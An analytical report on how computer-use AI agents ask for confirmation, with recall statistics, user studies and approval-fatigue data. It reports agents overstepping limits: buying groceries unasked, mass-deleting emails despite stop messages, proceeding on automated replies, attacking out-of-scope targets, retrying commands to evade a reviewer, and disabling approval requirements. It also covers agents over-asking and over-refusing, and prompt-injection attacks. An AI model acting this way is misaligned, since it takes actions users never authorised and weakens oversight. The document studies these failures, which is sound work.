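OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories, all drawn from the company's list of risky actions. Operator's confirmation recall, the share of necessary confirmations it asked for, averaged 92%. If every task counted equally, Operator went ahead without asking in about 49 of them.

With 607 tasks, chance alone would probably move the result by no more than two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is how much the result varied between categories, because OpenAI didn't publish a score for each one. Operator could have asked before nearly every purchase and still failed to ask before a quarter of the calendar deletions.

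OpenAI's own policy also determines which cases need a confirmation, so an agent can't fail this test on an action that the policy leaves out.

Operator's refusals were about as reliable as its confirmations. It refused 94% of a set of artificial high-risk requests, such as banking transactions.

OpenAI reported an overall recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It also gave separate scores for three critical kinds of action:

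- 100.0% for editing permissions, for example on a document in cloud storage
- 99.9% for sending high-stakes communications
- 100.0% for completing financial transactions

OpenAI warned that limitations in the test made the overall recall figure too low. It found that "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives", which seems to mean that the test often recorded a miss when the agent had behaved correctly. OpenAI didn't say how large the fraction was, but if half of the recorded misses were wrong, the true recall would be about 95.5%.

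The same table includes new scores for Operator, which got 90.8% with its original model and 92.1% with the later one based on o3. ChatGPT agent was no better overall than Operator, which it replaced, although the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. If the test undercounted confirmations for all three, the comparison may still be fair.

The scores for critical actions are more reassuring, since a missed confirmation before a payment usually does more harm than one before a calendar change. They also suggest that most of the real misses involved less serious actions. But OpenAI judged which actions were less serious, and a user might disagree, for example about a deleted calendar entry for a job interview.

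ChatGPT agent refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. When it failed to refuse, it might still have asked for confirmation before completing the task, but OpenAI didn't report how often that happened.

OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. This is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that failed one time in ten would still have a 43% chance of passing all eight.

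### GPT-5.5 and the newer test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) gives recall as a number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on financial transactions, 0.98 on high-stakes communication and 0.94 on "general confirmation". The table below converts these scores to percentages and adds the earlier results.

| Model or product | Version of the test | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | Overall or general |
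|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Original | Not published | Not published | 92% |
| Operator, original model (July 2025) | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 model (July 2025) | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | New | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | New | 99% | 99% | 91% |
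| GPT-5.4 Thinking | New | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | New | 100% | 98% | 94% |

The last column is not evidence of a rise from 91% to 94%, because OpenAI introduced what it called a "new improved version" of the confirmation test when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It ran the new version on some earlier general models, but the published results don't include Operator or ChatGPT agent, so we can't tell how either would have scored on it.

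The models' task also changed. The older test measured a habit Operator learned in training, while the newer one also measures how well a model follows a written policy. Even the scores in the last column may not all measure the same thing. ChatGPT agent's 91.0% was an overall score, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether "general confirmation" includes payments and important messages or only other actions.

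Comparisons within the new test are more reliable, and they show little progress. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored 94% on general confirmation. On high-stakes communication, GPT-5.5 scored two points lower than GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't comment on the drop or give the number of test cases, so the drop could be due to chance. If the 98% score is accurate, an agent sending 100 important messages would send about two without asking.

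Even an agent with a perfect score may sometimes fail to ask. OpenAI rounds scores to two decimal places, so a 1.00 could include up to one miss in 200. Unless it states otherwise, OpenAI also runs its system card tests offline, where a model doesn't face everything a live website might do.

### Three actions in one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room, email the details to a colleague and delete the old reservation from a calendar. The agent should ask before it pays, before it sends the email and before it deletes the entry.

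An agent that seems reliable for one action can be unreliable over a long task. If it asks with probability *p* before each of *n* actions, and its misses are independent, the chance that it fails to ask at least once is 1 − *p*ⁿ. At Operator's rate of 92%, that chance is about 22% for three actions and 57% for ten.

The 22% is a rough guide because it assumes that misses are independent, and they probably aren't. The same model makes all three decisions, often for the same reason. If it treats "just sort out my trip" as permission for everything, it may skip all three questions. If it always missed either all three or none, only 8% of tasks would include an action taken without asking, but each of those tasks would include three. If no task had more than one miss, the figure would be 24%. As long as recall is 92% for each action, the true figure must lie between these two, so 22% is near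 the top of the range.

Recall also varies with the action. If the email and the calendar deletion are treated as general cases, GPT-5.5's scores give a chance of 1 − (1.00 × 0.94 × 0.94), or about 12%, that the agent would take at least one action without asking. It would almost certainly ask about the hotel payment, so the remaining risk would be in the other two actions. The 22% and 12% figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure an improvement.

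Agents may also get worse over the course of a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this for "dots", agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026 to work continuously in the background. OpenAI gave each dot an initial task, several related tasks and a final task. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user explicitly saying so.

The dots went moderately beyond what they were allowed to do in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% with ten. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven total tasks to twelve should have raised the rate only to about 14%. The larger increase suggests that old permissions and information build up and confuse the agent, though chance may explain some of it. These errors included carrying information from one task to another and editing a shared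 document, so they weren't all missed confirmations. OpenAI found no severe cases.

Dots did better when a permission changed during a single task. They behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. In the four episodes OpenAI flagged, the dot's permissions were somewhat unclear. A user who wants to withdraw a permission would therefore do better to say so directly.

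### GPT-6 Astra's errors

OpenAI measured how often something went wrong when GPT-6 Astra did computer and browser tasks, rather than how often it asked for confirmation. The tasks took place in realistic workplace programs for email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI made them difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

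OpenAI ran the test with and without a written confirmation policy. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Lower figures are better.

| What went wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
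| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data disclosed without permission | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths and its unintended outcomes overall by more than half. This is useful evidence that confirmation rules work. It is easier to interpret than OpenAI's earlier claim that confirmations cut Operator's risk by about 90%, because OpenAI shows the results both with and without the policy.

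The policy helped Astra much less, mainly because Astra made few errors without it. In these deliberately difficult tasks, the policy, which users get by default, reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but had no clear effect on data disclosure.

These figures can't be converted into confirmation recall. An agent can avoid a bad outcome by emailing the right recipient without asking, but it would still have missed a confirmation. It can also avoid one by asking about everything, which would make it tiresome to use.

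In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports a larger fall, from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra, on an "internal computer use safety benchmark". As in the table above, the figures count unintended outcomes, and neither model had a confirmation policy. OpenAI used a simpler setup so that it could also test other companies' models, which probably explains why the results differ from the system card's 18.8% and 3.4%.

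Anthropic's models did worse than Astra on the same benchmark, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 18.3%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and warned that the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed.

OpenAI also selected the tasks because they tended to cause misbehaviour, and it did not say which models it used to find them. If it chose tasks that earlier OpenAI models had failed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would look worse than it should and the improvement would look larger.

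When OpenAI added its second reviewing agent, Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. The reduction was larger for the model that made more mistakes, as it was with the written policy in the other test.

OpenAI later tested dots on a harder selection of these tasks, using a confirmation policy written for agents that work on their own for long periods. The dots had a severe unintended outcome in 0.84% of cases. Testers had initially found that dots needed to handle sensitive disclosures and ask for confirmation better. OpenAI changed the policy, and the problems eased in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told a dot never to ask for permission.

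### Agents that ask but don't wait

OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes saw Astra ask for permission and then act without a user's answer in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. The challenge was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its written reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised them as automated.

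OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear whether the 27% is a share of all the cases AISI examined or only of those in which Astra asked. Attacking computer systems is also very different from ordering groceries, and Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with a real user. But the result shows that counting questions isn't enough, because an agent could score well on confirmation recall and still treat an automatic "message received" as a yes.

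AISI also found that clearer rules helped. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

OpenAI also tested how models respond to a refusal. After Auto-review blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of attempts, mostly by trying nearly the same command again, while Astra never did. When the barrier was a warning from the work environment, such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI created both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have learned from them.

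The 19% mostly involved low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other protections. The result still suggests that a warning on a website stops an agent less reliably than a refusal by Auto-review does.

### Tests by outside researchers

Academic researchers have tested whether models can recognise risky actions, a step that comes before asking for confirmation. Boyuan Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called *WebGuard* from 4,939 actions on 193 websites. People labelled each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and models had to predict the labels. The leading models of the time identified fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions.

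That is much lower than the recall OpenAI reported for its own agents, but the tests measure different things. The *WebGuard* models had to label actions according to the researchers' definitions, whereas OpenAI trained Operator and ChatGPT agent to follow OpenAI's policy. When the *WebGuard* researchers trained a small model on their labels, the share of high-risk actions it identified rose from 20% to 76%. This suggests that developers can't safely rely on a general model to work out which actions need confirmation from a vague instruction like "ask before anything risky". Models have improved since then, so these figures shouldn't be taken as rates for agents in late 2026.

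Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, checked whether hidden instructions could lead Astra to take harmful actions, including making unauthorised payments and deleting data. It used 1,810 known attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. According to OpenAI, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and its safeguards, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

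OpenAI's recall tests measure how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should. Gray Swan didn't measure this, but its results are relevant to how far a high recall score can be trusted. An agent that asks before 99% of ordinary payments may ask much less often on a page that an attacker has written to stop it from asking.

### Asking too often

An agent that asked before every click would have a confirmation recall of 100%, but hardly anyone would want to use it. A fair evaluation would therefore also measure how often the agent asks when the policy doesn't require it.

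Because most actions are harmless, an agent that asks before even a small share of the harmless ones can produce many needless questions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 need confirmation. With a recall of 94%, it asks before 47 of them. If it also asks before 5% of the other 950, it adds about 48 needless questions, so about half of its requests for approval are unnecessary.

No developer appears to publish how often its computer-use agent asks for confirmation when it doesn't need to. The confirmation results for Operator, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5 cover only cases in which the model should have asked. OpenAI did publish a similar figure for refusals. On a standard set of harmless requests, Operator avoided refusing only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious at launch and may also have made it ask too often, but there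 is no way to tell without a published rate.

OpenAI tracks needless confirmations in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In March 2026, it listed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it checks for, having found it in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. To estimate how often it happens, OpenAI removed identifying details from past conversations, had the new model write the last reply again, and labelled the results automatically. The estimate covers ChatGPT conversations in general, so it doesn't show how often an agent stops needlessly while using a website.

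OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card why it labels an agent that asks too many questions "deceptive", which is a surprising choice of word. One possible reason is that a model can ask "Shall I go ahead?" to put off work the user has already requested, which gives the false impression that it needs permission. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that asks twice about the same email because it is unsure of the rules, which is annoying but not misleading.

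OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that Astra may stop when users expect it to continue. Its entry on "unnecessary approval pauses" attributes some of them to unclear or conflicting rules in the instruction files that developers give the model. One remedy it suggests is to have Astra name the file and quote the rule whenever it stops for permission, so the developer can find the cause.

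OpenAI also offers sample instructions that make Astra ask for confirmation less often. Under one of them, Astra doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, read-only work, or anything the user has already authorised. An action counts as authorised if permission is "strongly implied from the task instruction".

Accepting strongly implied permission is looser than OpenAI's sample confirmation policy, which requires a new confirmation before the agent sends any message, even if the user asked for it. A user who writes "tell Dana I'll be late" has strongly implied permission to send the message, so an agent with both sets of instructions could reasonably send it or stop to ask. The looser sample still keeps user approval as the final step before some actions, such as publishing a website or writing to an outside application. But OpenAI doesn't report how this sample affects confirmation recall,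 and developers who use it to stop needless questions may lose some necessary ones too.

OpenAI comes closest to measuring both errors in its test of Auto-review for dots, described in the Astra system card. It measured how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work by giving it 5,000 real requests from employees' dots. To measure how often the reviewer caught actions the user hadn't allowed, OpenAI edited such actions into other records, with 30 examples in each of six categories. The reviewer generally did well, but was slightly weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

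A similar test would work for confirmations. A developer could run an agent on a set of ordinary tasks, count the times it asked when it didn't need to, and publish the result next to its recall. Users could then see whether higher recall came from better judgement or just from asking more often.

### The eggs and the inbox

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator found a dozen on the grocery service Instacart and bought them without asking him. With delivery charges and tip, they cost him about $31.

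Fowler had asked Operator only to search, but it made a purchase without asking him to confirm. OpenAI's rules already required Operator to ask before a purchase, so a better rule wouldn't have helped. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and said it would improve its safeguards.

One purchase is consistent with a recall of 92%, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such mistakes happened. Watch mode was the other main protection against a missed confirmation, but OpenAI didn't name grocery shops among the sites it covered. Five months later, ChatGPT agent scored 100.0% on financial transactions, but OpenAI didn't say whether it had changed the training because of Fowler's egg purchase.

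In the second case, the user had set up the confirmation herself. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She told it not to do anything until she approved. By her account, it began deleting emails in bulk and carried on when she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end it.

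Yue thought the size of her inbox was to blame. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task may replace the earlier part of its record with a summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI warns in its Astra announcement that each compaction can leave out details. Yue's agent seems to have lost the instruction to ask first in this way. It had worked well on a smaller test inbox, where it presumably had less to summarise.

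Yue's instruction was sensible, but it failed because it existed only as text in the conversation, where the agent could lose it. If the email program or the software around the model had blocked deletions until she clicked "approve", the agent couldn't have deleted anything even after losing the instruction. OpenClaw wasn't a commercial product with a company's promise to ask before deleting, and Yue described the episode as her own beginner's mistake.

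OpenAI has since given Astra another way to handle long coding sessions in Codex, at first as an experimental option. Astra can keep notes and search the earlier parts of the conversation instead of relying on one repeatedly shortened summary. This should make old instructions easier to find, but the model still has to start the search itself.

### Unasked actions in simulated work

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI looked for similar behaviour by simulating how the model would have handled 54,218 past Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) as serious enough that a reasonable user would probably object strongly. OpenAI's examples of that level include deleting cloud data without the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags.

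These rates are far lower than the 3% to 4% in the workplace tests because OpenAI used ordinary tasks instead of deliberately difficult ones. The rates cover coding work inside one company, so they may not apply to people who use an agent to shop or manage their email. The monitor may also have missed some cases. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

In one of the flagged cases, an employee asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failed code checks, fix them and merge the changes once certain conditions were met. Astra created the helper and gave it every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, which was more than the job required. It also turned off the requirement to approve each action, without asking the employee. Outside a simulation, skipping that one confirmation would have let the helper act every hour without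 asking for any, until someone noticed the setting.

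## How do users respond to being asked?

People who try computer-use agents complain that the agents ask too much and don't ask about the right things. When asked for approval, most people say yes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve about 97% of its requests, and in a test that Anthropic paid for, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

### What reviewers said

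Most published reactions come from journalists and enthusiasts who tried a product soon after its release. They aren't a representative sample of users, and they often chose tasks to see what the agent could do, so a mistake would have done them little harm.

In Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, the journalist Casey Newton described trying Operator on the day it came out. He asked it to help him buy groceries on Instacart. He shopped in San Francisco and expected Operator to ask where he lived and which shop he used, but it started looking for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. He eventually took control, signed in and picked his usual shop. Getting bananas, seltzer and raspberries into the cart took 15 minutes. Checking the price of an Uber took five minutes, because Operator needed his email address, his phone number and then a code Uber had sent him.

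Newton, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, concluded that Operator needed "a lot of hand-holding", but his frustration had little to do with confirmations. Operator failed to ask a simple question at the start, and later needed login details because its browser wasn't signed in to his accounts.

Other early users objected to the number of questions. TweakTown's *AI Agents like OpenAI's 'Operator' have a long way to go* quoted one who said Operator's follow-up questions cancelled out any time it saved. Futurism took the need to confirm every important task as a sign that the technology wasn't trustworthy yet.

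Willison was more sympathetic, noting that Operator often asked for confirmation in OpenAI's launch demonstration and calling it "understandably cautious". OpenAI's staff also took control during the demonstration to enter their card details for a purchase. These reviews less often express relief at being asked before a payment, perhaps because a confirmation that works gives a reviewer little to write about, whereas Fowler's eggs made the news because Operator bought them without asking.

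Some of Operator's pauses gave the user almost no basis for deciding whether to continue. Willison (2025) reproduced a screenshot from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which Operator had stopped because the screen contained the words "I can assist with any user request". It warned that the text might conflict with Brundage's instructions and offered a button labelled "Mark safe and resume". The sentence looks harmless, but a user has no good way to check this and must mark it safe to continue the task.

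Eric Hal Schwartz's complaint about Claude in Chrome was how much a single permission covered. In TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, he had Claude sort close to 900 loose files in his Google Drive, and it set aside the ones it was unsure about for him to place. He also had it check his balances in several reward programmes, which it did unsupervised, even when it submitted passwords. He liked the convenience but worried that Claude might sign in to an account without his knowing. He accepted that Claude asks for permission when such a task begins, but he was still uneasy because he had agreed to something broad and then stopped watching.

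### Which questions people want

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed 31 people who had never used an AI agent as they tried Operator or Manus, a similar product. When the task was to make slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, and some misunderstood this hand-off as a request to make the slides themselves. One participant said it was like giving the agent a job and the agent "throwing the job back at me".

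Participants rated Operator's usability at 88.8 out of 100 for planning a holiday, but 69.8 for making slides. The repeated requests to sign in may have contributed to the lower score, although Operator also froze on some slide-making websites without explaining why. At least one participant didn't want to give an agent access to a Google account.

Other participants wanted the agent to ask more. One complained that it had planned a trip without asking whether they wanted one bed or two, or a pool view. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were also frustrated that agents chose between several good options without consulting them, even though Operator asked before it placed an order. A confirmation at the end of a booking can't fully fix this, because the agent has already picked the room and the user has to accept it or start again.

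That study was about dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for one when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Someone who checks that the agent has picked the right hotel might therefore miss a ticked box for travel insurance beside it.

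In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked at when an agent should stop during a long task so the user can check its work. They first interviewed eight people who had used ChatGPT agent, Manus and Browser Use. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to find out whether the work was right. But one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

The researchers then built a mathematical model that picks stopping points to minimize the total expected time. It weighs the time a user spends on each check against the time needed to find a mistake, fix it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these stops to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 13.5% less time.

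These stops were for finding mistakes, not for giving permission to pay or send something. Zhou and colleagues compared them only with a check at the end, so the result doesn't show how people would react to more frequent stops. But it does suggest that people accept an interruption when it saves them work, and Newton's exchange about login codes didn't save any.

An agent can also stop at the right moment without the user realising that the moment matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was based on a plan, but participants using plans didn't show an equally large improvement in stopping problematic actions once they were visible. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised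 that they needed to make a decision.

### How much Claude Code can show about browsing

Studies of browsing agents have involved dozens of people. Anthropic has far more data on Claude Code, which for most of its history asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. But programming differs from shopping in ways that affect how carefully people read these requests.

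How well users judge a request depends partly on their expertise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes user approval as workable for Claude Code only because the typical user is a developer who can read a command and judge its risk. Anthropic doesn't expect the same of office workers who use its Cowork agent. Browsing requests can be easier to judge, since anyone can tell whether the agent has chosen the wrong shoes, but the same person may not know whether an unfamiliar web address is safe.

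The number of requests differs too. According to Anthropic, developers may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. An agent that follows OpenAI's advice might ask only twice while buying a pair of shoes, so its user is less likely to start clicking "yes" out of habit. Claude in Chrome's Manual mode is closer to Claude Code, because it can ask before every action.

Mistakes in code are also usually easier to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. Nearly half were in software engineering, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible. A developer who approves a change without reading it can often restore the old version, so approving quickly may be sensible. Quick approval is less sensible when an agent asks only about payments and emails.

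Repetition and hurry aren't specific to coding, so their effects are more likely to carry over to other tasks. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software worker described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing to finish something. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites older research on permission prompts, most of it outside software development, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and don't always understand the requests they see.

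Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop scrutinising requests after seeing many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both consider it a core weakness of approving actions one at a time.

### Nearly every request gets a yes

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve them without reading.

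The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users read requests carefully, because it also depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. Suppose Claude makes 1,000 requests and ten of them should be refused. A perfectly careful user approves 99% of the requests, while a user who never reads them approves 100%.

A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because a reviewer can examine every request and still approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, is automated and does not tire, yet it refused only seven of 720 requests, or about 1%. It reviews a different set of requests from the ones Claude Code users see.

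The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions. The mix of users also changed, since the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual requests. People using the same product are therefore willing to say no, but they don't necessarily read plans more carefully, since a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because they would prefer to fix the problem another way, but they have little reason to object to a command to run the tests.

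Users' settings are better evidence that the requests tire people. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. Many of these rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python code to run. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users chose to see fewer requests, though they may have read every one they did see.

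*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same habit in reports about how agents handle files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show the code in the file. The two groups overlap slightly. The reports don't show how often agents cause trouble in general.

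### One dangerous command among the routine ones

A better way to find out whether people read the requests is to plant one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for what it called a coding study. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in a chart caption, but doesn't say how much experience they had or whether they had used Claude Code before.

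The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval did not run the command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that people had approved and allowed only six that people had refused.

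Combining the two kinds of review would have blocked few more commands than the classifier did alone. People caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, so blocking any command that either one refused would have raised the total from 937 to 943. People may have missed the others because those commands were less obviously dangerous, but Anthropic doesn't give examples.

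Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

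The test may underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because testers had no files to lose and paid participants may assume that whoever designed the study made everything in it safe. It may also overestimate their care, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was supposed to be easy to recognise as dangerous. Even if real users caught three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

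Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The research company recorded the answers, but Anthropic chose what to test and report. Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands people or the classifier refused in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In March, Anthropic had reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so the 89% probably didn't come from blocking almost everything, although the classifier had changed by August.

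The classifier has also done less well on real cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from its staff's sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". The August test suggests that few people review that carefully over a long session, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than the people who do.

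Other automatic systems make mistakes too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic supported its test with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live company database. An AI model graded the sessions. The manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work.

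Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that a classifier was better than asking people to approve actions constantly. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence about deliberate attacks. In his example, an attacker publishes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some "model files" before it runs the tests. The download command would steal the user's data, but it would look normal, so a person would probably approve it as well.

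### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns over the same range of experience, where a turn is the work between a user's message and Claude's next stop.

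Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that account, but also less reassuring ones. People who let Claude run have more opportunities to interrupt it, because it isn't stopping to ask. And people who reached 750 sessions probably liked working with agents from the beginning, so they may differ from new users in more than experience.

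Users often interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was adding technical context or correcting something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic has also warned that this kind of supervision depends on the user noticing that the agent has gone off track, which gets harder as agents do more complicated work.

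Interrupting a browsing agent is a poor substitute for confirming its actions beforehand. A developer who sees Claude editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file, but by the time a user sees an agent click "Send", it is usually too late to stop the message.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that individual people become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. It compared each reviewer's early decisions with their later ones and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments.

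Yu and colleagues consider habit and a growing workload the most likely explanation for the rise. The effect remained after they accounted for the passage of time, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Better code from the agents could still explain part of the rise, and the reviewers may have learned when to trust it. People seem to become less thorough even at reviewing finished code, which takes much longer than answering a permission request.

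### How much harm can asking prevent?

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the person then notices what is wrong. If the agent asks about a share *r* of its harmful mistakes, and the person catches a share *c* of the mistakes they are asked about, the share prevented is:

*r* × *c*

Operator's confirmation recall was 92%, so *r* can be set at 0.92. If users caught every mistake they were asked about, *c* would be 1 and confirmations would prevent 92% of the harm. If they caught only the same share as the testers in Anthropic's study, *c* would be 0.136 and confirmations would prevent about 12.5%. At that rate, out of 1,000 harmful mistakes, the agent would fail to ask about 80, and users would approve 795 and stop 125.

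This calculation is an illustration, because it combines figures from different products. The 0.92 comes from OpenAI's tests of a browsing agent, and the 0.136 comes from people reading programming commands. The 0.92 also covers every action that needed a confirmation, whether or not the agent had made a mistake. If an agent misreads a page, that error may cause it both to take a harmful action and to fail to ask, so *r* could be lower for mistakes than for actions in general.

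The table shows how the result changes with other values from the same sources.

| How often the agent asks (*r*) | How often the person catches the mistake (*c*) | Share of harmful mistakes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.00 (everyone notices) | 92% |
| 0.92 | 0.17 (testers early in a session) | about 16% |
| 0.92 | 0.136 (all testers) | about 12.5% |
| 0.92 | 0.05 (testers after 50 or more requests) | about 5% |
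| 1.00 (the agent always asks) | 0.136 (all testers) | about 14% |

OpenAI's claim that confirmations cut Operator's risk by about 90% holds only if *c* is near the top of the table. With *r* at 0.92, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes shown to them.

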